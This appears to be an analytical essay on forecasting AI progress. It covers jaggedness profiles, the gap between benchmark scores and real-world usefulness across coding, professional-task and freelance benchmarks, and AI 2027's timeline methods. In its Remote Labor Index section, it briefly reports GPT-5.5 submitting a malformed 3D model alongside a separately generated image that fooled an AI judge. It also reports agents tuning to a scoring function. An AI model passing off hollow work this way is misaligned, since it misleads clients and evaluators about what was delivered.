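A list of surprising failures cannot show whether models are becoming more or less uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose comparing a model with people on every task in a chosen set. They convert the model's score on each task into a distance from the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation.

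A value of 1 means the model is one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group. The list of these values is the model's jaggedness profile. Values beyond a limit, such as 3 in either direction, count as the limit, which keeps one superhuman skill from outweighing the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the values in the profile. A model with the same value on every task has an index of 0.

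Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate this with two tasks, a mathematics contest called AIME and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on both tasks and less jagged, because it improved most where its predecessor was weak. However, its mathematics score had little room to rise. AIME has 15 questions, and the comparison group averages 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so even a perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the mean. Saturated tests can therefore make a model look less jagged than it is.

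The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. AIME attracts strong mathematics students, whereas the puzzle baseline comes from a broader group. Compared with the general public, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. The index would then still fall, from 2.01 for the older model to about 1.27 for the newer one, but both models would look more jagged. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to establish a trend.

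For forecasts about work, the lowest values in the profile may matter more than the index. A model that was one standard deviation below people at everything would have a perfect index of 0 but be of little use. Morris and colleagues recognise this and measure a model's progress towards artificial general intelligence by its weakest abilities.

### What a hard test reveals about a person

The objection based on jaggedness, or uneven ability, is that the same test result supports different conclusions about people and models. Someone who excels at olympiad mathematics can usually do simpler things too, because people share the same kind of brain and usually learn the easy things first. Models learn from whatever text, images and practice tasks their developers supply, and not in order of difficulty, so a high score on a hard test doesn't justify assuming that they can do simpler things.

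People who raise this objection can accept that a model's mathematical skill is real. The objection is also compatible with the general factor in benchmark scores. That factor describes differences between models, while jaggedness describes differences between a single model's skills, so a skill can improve along with all the others and still lag far behind them.

An average score can almost completely hide a severe weakness in one skill. A model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time at nine skills and 10 per cent of the time at a tenth has an average success rate of 86.5 per cent. If a job needs all ten skills and failures are independent, the model completes it only about 6 per cent of the time (0.95⁹ × 0.10). A model that succeeds 86.5 per cent of the time at every skill has the same average but would complete the job about 23 per cent of the time.

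Now suppose a developer raises the tenth skill to 95 per cent. The average rises by only 8.5 points, but the model completes the job about 60 per cent of the time, ten times as often as before. So a forecaster who watches the average could be far too optimistic while the weakness lasts, then be surprised by how quickly things change once it is gone. The completion rate rises just as much if a person takes over the tenth skill and is as good at it as the model is at the others.

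### Putting people and models on one scale

One research team has tried to place people on the same scale as the models in the Epoch Capabilities Index by treating nine groups, from average people to committees of experts, as extra test-takers.

In Epoch's formula, a test-taker with more ability should do better on every benchmark. But most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score close to chance on doctoral-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale would have to place average people both above and below those models. Epoch initially got around this by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removed the tests on which models looked worst.

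It then gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, a difficulty, and a minimum score that guessing would achieve. In simplified form,

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d),

where g is the guessing score, the a's are abilities, the w's are weights, d is the difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The group named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The table shows where it placed the leading models at the end of August 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out.

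| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ | Unclear, as no leading model took the most relevant tests |

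The four-ability version was much better than the one-ability version at predicting scores it had not been fitted to. This supports the critics' claim that a single number leaves out something important when the comparison includes people.

The details are much less certain. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. With so little data, repeated runs settled on the same four abilities only after the group assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, with leading models still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

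A high position on one of these scales can also mean different things for people and models. On one chemistry test, people with chemistry doctorates scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent. The group attributes the models' lead in science mainly to how much they can recall across a whole field, which is only a small part of doing research.

Another limitation of the formula is that it adds the abilities together, so a very strong one can compensate for a very weak one. The group also tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its skills at once, as the imaginary job above does, but could not get a stable answer from it. The published scales therefore can't be used to estimate how often one missing skill would make a model fail.

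### Are the weakest skills catching up?

Short-timeline forecasters can reply that weak skills are improving too, often faster than strong ones. The record score on clocks rose fivefold in a year, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to over 60 per cent in about five months. The research group's trend for fluid intelligence would reach expert level by spring 2027, although that estimate depends on the group's assumptions and changes by months or years in the less common runs.

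But we mostly hear about weaknesses that someone has turned into a benchmark, which developers then know about and can train models to fix. Illingworth makes this point about reading clocks, a task with a right answer and an unlimited supply of labelled examples. It would be much harder to build a benchmark or train a model for a skill that lacks these, like judging how much work a tired person can take on.

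The differences among leading models on clock photographs also suggest that each developer has to fix this weakness for itself. If general progress were fixing it, models with similar overall ability should read clocks about equally well. A fairer test of the reply would use randomly chosen simple tasks, including many unpublished ones, and track the worst results over several generations of models.

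Forecasters who give this reply concede that models do not yet have the general ability in question. They predict that models will acquire it, at a date that depends on how quickly the slowest important skill improves.

### Is the human profile the right yardstick?

Some of what looks like unevenness comes from using people as the standard. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People are extremely jagged compared with a computer, since they can recognise a friend across a street but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers. A system can also be very useful without resembling a person. GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on new products even though it was unreliable on other tasks.

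This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a model that misreads clocks must be unintelligent, but it is a weaker defence of forecasts that AI will do most cognitive work. Employers designed today's jobs for people, and job descriptions seldom list the skills that every adult has. A model that lacks one of those skills can fail at a job even if it excels at everything in the description, so the human profile is a sensible standard for judging whether a model can replace workers.

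Companies could instead redesign jobs around what models do well and leave the rest to people. Morris and colleagues suggest that highly jagged systems are more likely to complement workers than to replace them, but that smoother systems might quickly replace workers once cheap enough. They have no labour-market data to test this hypothesis. If it is right, jaggedness delays full automation even if AI is already very valuable.

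The reply also weakens the forecasters' own case, because Aschenbrenner's comparison of models to schoolchildren is much less convincing if models and people have such different profiles of ability.

### Does AI research need a general ability?

A forecaster can also accept that models are uneven and argue that the unevenness doesn't matter for AI research. A system doesn't need to read clocks or fold laundry to write training code and run experiments. If it can automate the research, that research may produce better systems without the remaining weaknesses. Morris and colleagues regard this as a real possibility. They note that engineering is a large bottleneck in machine-learning research, so models that excel at coding could speed up the research even if they remained poor at finding new ideas.

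How much this helps depends on how much work is left for people. Suppose engineering takes up 60 per cent of the time on a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 40 + 6 = 46 per cent as long as before, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, research could go only 2.5 times as fast until AI also helped with the other 40 per cent. A few very strong skills can speed up research considerably, but full automation requires AI to be competent at every necessary part of it.

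Judgement is the part most likely to be missing, since both Greenblatt and METR found models weak at it. Unlike clock reading, judgement is part of the work the forecast is about. Models show the same gap between narrow skill and sound judgement when they try to run a business.

Forecasters who give this reply abandon the claim that the ability is general. They can no longer treat progress on unrelated benchmarks as support for an early date, because their argument depends only on the skills used in research. The argument can still support a forecast that AI research will be automated soon, but a forecast about most cognitive work also requires the premise that automated researchers could quickly fix whatever models still do badly, including tasks for which nobody has a good test.

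## Why do high-scoring systems achieve less at work?

A model can do well on a benchmark of professional tasks and still be little help to a professional. This evaluation gap comes partly from scoring, because an automatic check can pass work that an employer would reject. The tasks also contribute, because test writers usually put everything a model needs into the instructions, whereas an employee has to find out what the client wants, where the figures are and which of two conflicting emails is right. Jobs also last longer than tests, so an early mistake has more time to spoil later work.

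### Code that passes the tests

The most direct evidence comes from scoring the same code in two ways. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's code passed those programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged none ready to merge into the projects without further work.

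Four of the 15 submissions passed every test. All four included too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a submission like these, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. So the model did a lot of useful work on these tasks but didn't finish any of them.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeats the comparison on a larger scale. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 submissions that five AI models wrote for SWE-bench Verified. METR also gave them 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and did not tell them who had written the code. The maintainers would have merged only 68 per cent of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' merge rates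 by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or did not fix the bug. OpenAI's audits found the opposite problem, which is that some tests reject correct fixes. A benchmark can have both problems.

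METR also converted the two scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. If the sixfold difference is real and stays the same size, it amounts to 2.6 doublings, or less than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Forecasters can account for a constant gap by making their predicted dates slightly later.

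A widening gap would be more serious, but the study has only weak evidence of one. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that set records when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the merge rate rose faster than the automatic score.

The models had a single attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after the maintainer's comments. METR thinks that better prompting and some feedback would fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. Automatic scores are still misleading about what a model delivers when nobody corrects it.

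### Work that comes with full instructions

Tests of code leave out most professions. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, turn their own past work into tasks. Each task includes a request, often with files such as spreadsheets or design drawings, and the result that the professional produced. For 220 of the tasks, which take a person almost seven hours each on average, other experts in the same occupation compared that result with a model's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

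The requests behind this apparent near-parity are unusually complete. In a further experiment, the researchers cut them to 42 per cent of their length by leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software or knowledge that professionals seldom write down.

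A near-expert success rate also saves less time than one might expect, because somebody has to check the work. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. On average this takes

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, H is the time the expert would need alone, and w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues measured an average of 404 minutes for H and 109 minutes for R, and used the rate at which a model beat the professional for w.

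| Model | Share of comparisons won | Model's speed relative to an expert | Expert's speed with the model, relative to working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 took only about four and a half minutes per task, but an expert who tried it first and reviewed its work would still take 360 minutes instead of 404. An expert who used GPT-4o would lose time. With these averages, a model has to succeed on about 28 per cent of tasks before trying it saves time. Even a model that always succeeded would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because the review takes nearly two hours.

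The formula understates GPT-5's usefulness by having the expert start again after rejecting a draft, when a sensible expert would correct a decent one. Graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but worse than the professional's. But the formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes that the reviewer misses, which makes the model look more useful than it is. Graders considered about 3 per cent of the losing work catastrophic, meaning that it would do serious harm in real use.

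### When AI does the grading

Each human comparison took over an hour, which makes GDPval expensive to repeat for every new model, so OpenAI built an automatic grader. Its judgements matched the experts' 66 per cent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, in which AI models compare the submissions. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a single AI judge did this until a panel of three took over in June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also lists a panel for the current version.

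A grader that disagrees with experts slightly more often than experts disagree with each other might not distort the trend if its errors are random, but it would if it increasingly favoured newer models. Researchers have found this kind of error on another benchmark, the Remote Labor Index.

### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as redesigning an engagement ring or making an animated advertisement. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

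In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects, only weeks after Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 47.6 per cent on GDPval. Both benchmarks use professional work and require professional quality, so a difference in standards can't explain much of the gap. The content probably matters more, because GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects have a lot of video, audio and three-dimensional models, for which the agent has to operate specialised software.

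Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8 per cent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent. All three models had a better harness than their predecessors. They could use more than 30 professional programs on a virtual desktop, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the harness, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

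The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge until its verdicts matched the human ones on four earlier models, then used it on newer models.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, average | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
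| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The acceptance rate rose by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5 when people judged the work, but roughly sixfold when an AI did. One of GPT-5.5's submissions suggests why. A client had asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open the project in the right program and inspect the geometry, which is the kind of work AI agents do badly.

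The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI grading is useful for comparing them. It is much less reliable for measuring how much they have improved. Nobody has shown that the panel for GDPval-AA makes the same mistake, but having three judges from different developers gives little protection against a weakness that all three share.

The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, measured by the time a person would need. Agents failed at some short jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours. Time horizons are therefore not a useful measure on this benchmark, and the length of a job is not enough to explain why agents fail at it.

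Even these projects are tidier than most jobs, because they leave out work that involves direct contact with the client or that has to be evaluated over a long period. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that whole professions can be automated.

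### Running a business for a year

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, tests whether a model can sustain a long task by having it run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, negotiates with suppliers and sets prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. The best models have earned about $10,000, while a good human would earn an estimated $60,000 or more.

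Profit exaggerates differences in skill because it is what remains after costs. A manager who pays $93 instead of $60 for goods that sell for $100 earns about a sixth as much, even if the two managers are equally good at everything except bargaining. The human figure is also an estimate, not a score from people playing the simulation. The result is better evidence that models miss a lot of potential profit than that they have a sixth of a person's ability.

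AA-Briefcase tests a different part of office work, finding what matters in a large, messy set of files. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four projects, each lasting several weeks, with 91 tasks in total. The nearly 2,000 source files include exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some of the files contradict each other. An AI system might have to build a financial model or prepare a board presentation, following requirements that appear only in an old message.

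At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark but met every requirement on only 3 per cent of tasks. This standard is strict, since a model that passed each of 20 independent checks 85 per cent of the time would pass all of them only about 4 per cent of the time. The launch results also include no human professionals for comparison. But strictness does not fully explain the low score, because on 31 of the 91 tasks no model passed more than half of the checks.

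Missing context accounts for part of the difficulty. The strongest models passed about 55 per cent of the checks that needed only the instructions, but about 40 per cent of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models often submitted something unusable or nothing at all. Stronger ones usually submitted complete work that ignored some of the requirements, a failure that a busy manager could more easily miss.

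AA-Briefcase is easier in other ways than the job it imitates. A model starts each task afresh, often with a standard version of the previous week's work, so its earlier mistakes don't carry over. AI judges grade the work without seeing the source files. Artificial Analysis tells them to check that citations are present and specific, but not to fail a citation because they can't open the source, so an invented reference could pass.

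Andon Labs has gone further than any of these tests by putting AI agents in charge of a real café and a real shop, with people doing the physical work. Real customers and suppliers behave in ways that no test designer planned. The experiments are a good way to find out what kinds of mistakes agents make, but a weak measure of how far agents are behind people. Neither business has a matching one under a human manager, and curiosity about an AI-run café may bring in customers that an ordinary new café would not get.

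### Programmers with AI tools

Most workers use AI as an assistant, so its effect on their output is a better measure of its current value than what agents can do alone. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

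The study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet used tasks from the same trial, and METR thinks its findings partly explain the slowdown. If an assistant's code works but falls short of the project's standards, the programmer has to read it, fix it and sometimes abandon it. Experts who know the project well lose the most time this way, because they could have written good code quickly themselves. The result is much weaker evidence about beginners, or about people working on code they have never seen.

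In METR's follow-up, which used newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some withheld tasks that they did not want to risk doing without it, so AI probably helped less on the tasks that remained. Among programmers from the first trial, METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger. The 19 per cent slowdown is therefore out of date, but nobody has a good measurement to replace it.

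Faster coding also doesn't necessarily produce much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads did not rise to match. Before a release, people still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what fails. If coding had originally taken up about 36 per cent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 per cent. The real causes are surely more complicated, since activity is not the same as speed and some of the extra code may be worthless. But the figures fit the view that AI has sped up coding much more than the rest of the job.

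### Is messy work catching up?

Forecasters can reply that models are also improving at messy tasks (those with unclear goals, slow feedback or changing circumstances), but started from a lower base. The sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index is their best example. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, calls it a significant improvement, using an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent, which covered only 218 of the projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports the same figure. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose model holds the record, but human evaluators at another organisation produced the result.

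Some older data suggest how far models' performance on messy tasks might lag behind their performance on tidier ones. METR had divided its tasks into more and less messy ones, and for AI 2027 Nikola Jurkovic compared when models reached the same success rate on each. On tasks under an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60 per cent of the messier ones in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that level on the tidier ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was only 7 months.

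A lag of this size would be a small problem for a short-timeline forecast. However, even METR's messier tasks have results that a program can check, so they are much tidier than running a café. For longer tasks, Jurkovic also compares success rates of about 10 per cent, so a handful of tasks could change the result.

These results show that models are improving at messy work, but no measure so far shows whether the gap between tidy and messy work is narrowing. Scores in percentage points can easily mislead. Suppose models score 20, 50, 80 and 95 per cent on tidy tasks in four successive years, and 5, 20, 50 and 80 per cent on messy ones. The gap grows from 15 to 30 points and then shrinks to 15, although messy work is exactly one year behind throughout. A forecaster needs to know whether the lag in time is changing. METR's comparison with maintainers comes closest to measuring this, but its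 results on the trend are too noisy to tell.

### Slow adoption and growing sales

Another reply is that the economy takes time to use a new technology. Patwardhan and colleagues point to electricity, aeroplanes and computers, which took years or decades to spread because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. On this view, we should expect weak effects on output for now, and tests of ability are an earlier sign of the technology's impact.

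Slow adoption is a good explanation for weak effects in national statistics, and perhaps for some of the difference between coding activity and releases. It can't explain why clients would reject most of the freelance work or why maintainers would reject code that passes the tests. In those experiments, the researchers gave the work directly to the models, so no company had to reorganise.

Adoption may also change which jobs people want done. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. This suggests that some clients respond to AI by starting more ambitious projects, not just by cutting the freelancer's pay. But both companies profit from enthusiasm about AI, and larger budgets don't show how much of the work AI can do.

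The forecasters' third reply is that OpenAI's revenue growth would be hard to explain if the gains on benchmarks were illusory. Its annualised revenue grew from about $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and businesses seldom keep increasing their spending on a product that does nothing for them.

Customers can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's trial did when they thought it had sped them up. But companies have more reason than individuals to check, and more time to notice a mistake. Such mistakes might explain a few quarters of growth, but they are unlikely to explain years of it.

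Revenue is much weaker evidence that the evaluation gap is small, because AI is cheap enough to be worth buying even if it usually fails. On the 220 GDPval tasks, an expert's time cost an average of $361 per task, and GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. If the expert tried GPT-5 once, reviewed its work and redid the task when necessary, the average cost would be about $307, using the same formula as before with costs in place of times. The customer would save about $54 per task even though the model fails three times out of five. Spending could therefore keep growing fast while most of the work still depended on people. Sales can also come mainly from one kind of work, such as coding, so they are no evidence that the ability is general.

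### Adding time for the gap

The benchmarks-and-gaps method in AI 2027 accounts for the evaluation gap by adding time to the forecast after models saturate RE-Bench. Each RE-Bench task has a scoring function that the model can consult at any time. The forecasters defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human could score with eight hours per task. They extended past scores along an S-shaped curve and predicted saturation in 2026.

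The forecasters ordered the abilities that such a model would still lack into increasingly hard milestones. First, the model must complete projects of about a month, with clear instructions and tests. Then it must do so in a codebase of up to 500,000 lines, and then with no tests and only a vague description of the goal. Later milestones add several interacting projects, the specialised work of an AI company, and much lower cost and higher speed.

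Lifland, Jurkovic and the professional forecasting group FutureSearch each estimated how long these steps would take. The table gives their median estimates in months, assuming AI progress continues at its 2024 pace.

| Missing ability | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer projects | 16 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
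| Several projects at once | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Gaps nobody has thought of | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 32.6 | 42.5 | 74.6 |

If RE-Bench were saturated at the end of 2026, these sums would give arrival dates for the superhuman coder of about September 2029, mid-2030 and early 2033. Adding medians gives only a rough total, and the median of the total is probably higher than the sum because each estimate has a long tail of much larger values.

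The simulation's medians were earlier, at 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch, mainly because the simulation lets AI speed up its own development as the gaps close. Jurkovic expected AI to make software progress 5.5 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrives, and Lifland expected 8.5 times. Jurkovic also expected RE-Bench to be saturated sooner than the others did. A month after publication, Lifland revised the model, mainly to better account for diminishing returns to research, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

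### Why FutureSearch expects a longer wait

FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, even though it expected the step to longer projects to take less time than he did. The entire difference comes from the other rows, including 12 months from working without supplied feedback, 9 from unknown gaps and 8 from large codebases. The two forecasts use the same method but differ by four years, mostly because of the evaluation gap and hardly at all because of how fast models improve at tidy tasks.

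The FutureSearch forecasters had good reason to worry that AI agents would get less feedback at work than on benchmarks. On RE-Bench, agents consulted the scoring function about 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings until the score went up. An engineer usually has no scoring function and has to learn what a dozen colleagues want, which changes from month to month. FutureSearch also thought that training models to work on very large codebases might require artificial practice data, which could be hard to produce.

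Lifland's estimate for the same step shows how much of this is guesswork. He guessed how much RE-Bench scores depend on repeated attempts and intermediate feedback, multiplied by 2 to 10 because real work is much harder to evaluate, and then reduced the result because he assumed progress on long projects would already have closed most of the gap. His range was 0.8 to 45 months. He also wrote that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. That experience is a reason to move towards FutureSearch's numbers.

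METR's later comparison with maintainers provides a rough check on the lag. The sixfold difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon equals about 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, which falls between Lifland's 6 months and FutureSearch's 18. But the human fixes in that sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average. In a 10,000-line project, a bad early decision can make everything built on it harder to change, so the lag could well be longer.

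The method estimates each ability separately, though the abilities probably overlap. A model that can manage a month-long project must already cope with some poor feedback, which is why the forecasters shortened several of the later steps. Their dates are too early if they shortened those steps too much, and too late if a single underlying skill closes most of the gaps at once, as supporters of broad spillover from RLVR would expect.

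The AI 2027 team no longer uses benchmarks-and-gaps as its main method. At the end of December 2025 it published the AI Futures Model, which returns to extrapolating time horizons and also forecasts how fast progress will be after AI research is automated. Lifland had earlier preferred benchmarks-and-gaps because it dealt with the gaps explicitly instead of adjusting the required horizon for them. The new model accounts for the evaluation gap mainly through the choice of that horizon. A forecaster who thinks real work is ten times as demanding as METR's tasks of the same length must set the required horizon ten times as long, which adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at one doubling every four months.

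## What results would change the forecasters' reading?

A new result favours one reading of benchmark gains over another only if it is more likely under that reading. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that one shared ability drives most of the gains and that developers train each skill separately. Researchers then give several generations of models a secret test of an unusual skill. This person puts the chance that scores will rise at 0.8 if models have one shared ability and 0.4 if their skills are separate. A rise would move the odds from even to 2 to 1 in favour of a shared ability. The chances of no rise are 0.2 and 0.6, so that result would move the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of separate skills.

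Most new benchmark results are much less informative. Under either explanation, next year's models have perhaps a 0.95 probability of being better at competition mathematics, because developers train heavily on it. Since the improvement is equally likely under both, it doesn't change their relative odds, however impressive the score.

Similar tests also add less evidence than they seem to. If the secret test was a puzzle game and scores rose, a rise on another puzzle game is likely under either explanation, because the developers may have trained their models on puzzle games in general. If the probabilities of that second rise under the two explanations are 0.9 and 0.75, it moves the odds from 2 to 1 to only 2.4 to 1. A test of an unrelated skill that was as informative as the first test would have moved them to 4 to 1.

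### Which results would help?

The predictions in this table are inferences from the two explanations, and neither forecasters nor critics have signed up to them.

| Possible result | If models share one ability | If skills are separate | Measured so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on unusual secret tests | Rise along with other benchmarks | Stay flat until developers train on something similar | Partly: scores on an undisclosed game have risen |
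| Delay between success on clean tasks and on messy ones | Stays the same or shrinks | Grows | Not reliably |
| Ability in fields without RLVR | Rises after training in other fields | Rises only after training in that field | In small models only |
| Learning during a task | Improves along with other skills | Improves only if developers train for it | In one board game, where the cause is unclear |
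| Research speed once AI does most of the coding | Keeps increasing, because judgement improves too | Levels off while people do the rest | At one company, with most of the key evidence secret |

Research speed is the hardest of these to interpret. Wiblin points out that a company could automate its whole staff and still only double its pace of research, because it would run short of chips for experiments. If research levelled off, outsiders could not easily tell whether the cause was the models' poor judgement or a shortage of chips.

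A more direct test is to compare the research directions that models and people choose. Anthropic has tried this with Claude Mythos, which proposed a better direction in 64 per cent of hand-picked cases where Anthropic's researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20 per cent of cases where they thought they had chosen well. These numbers are rough because AI models judged which direction was better. Repeating the comparison on new models with human judges would be very informative. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports more favourable preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas. However, the tasks had checkable answers, which most research decisions lack.

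### Conditions that forecasters have stated

Andon Labs' AI-run shop and café were both losing money in July 2026. Wiblin said then that if they began to make a profit and compete with businesses managed by people, it would be a "really big update" towards AI that can do entire jobs. This would be good evidence because training on easily checked tasks is unlikely to produce a good shopkeeper unless the skills generalize far beyond those tasks.

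He also said he would be impressed if models solving mathematics problems began having sudden insights that recast the whole problem. Developers do not directly reward such insights, so they might indicate a deeper understanding that carries over to other research. He assumes that AI will become superhuman at mathematics, so further problems solved without such insights would hardly affect his forecast.

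Other people may give mathematics more weight. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent in November 2026. He did so amid a run of scientific results. One was a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude. The proof has passed independent technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for it, has not yet recognised it. Legg's odds rose from even to about 1.9 to 1, almost as large a change as in the invented example. If the mathematics caused his revision, he and Wiblin disagree about how surprising such results are.

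Ryan Greenblatt's median estimate of the wait for AI that could replace a company's programmers would fall from four years to about 1.3 if he came to believe that AI had truly made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he defines such a gain as AI being as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Greenblatt's own guess was a gain of 1.55 times.

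He converts such gains into faster AI progress with a simple formula:

speed of progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓,

where L is how many times faster the staff work. The exponent is less than 1 because faster staff do not get more computing power for their experiments. The fixed third is progress that comes from larger training runs, which staff speed does not affect. A true fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, while a gain of 1.55 times would make it only about 1.2 times as fast.

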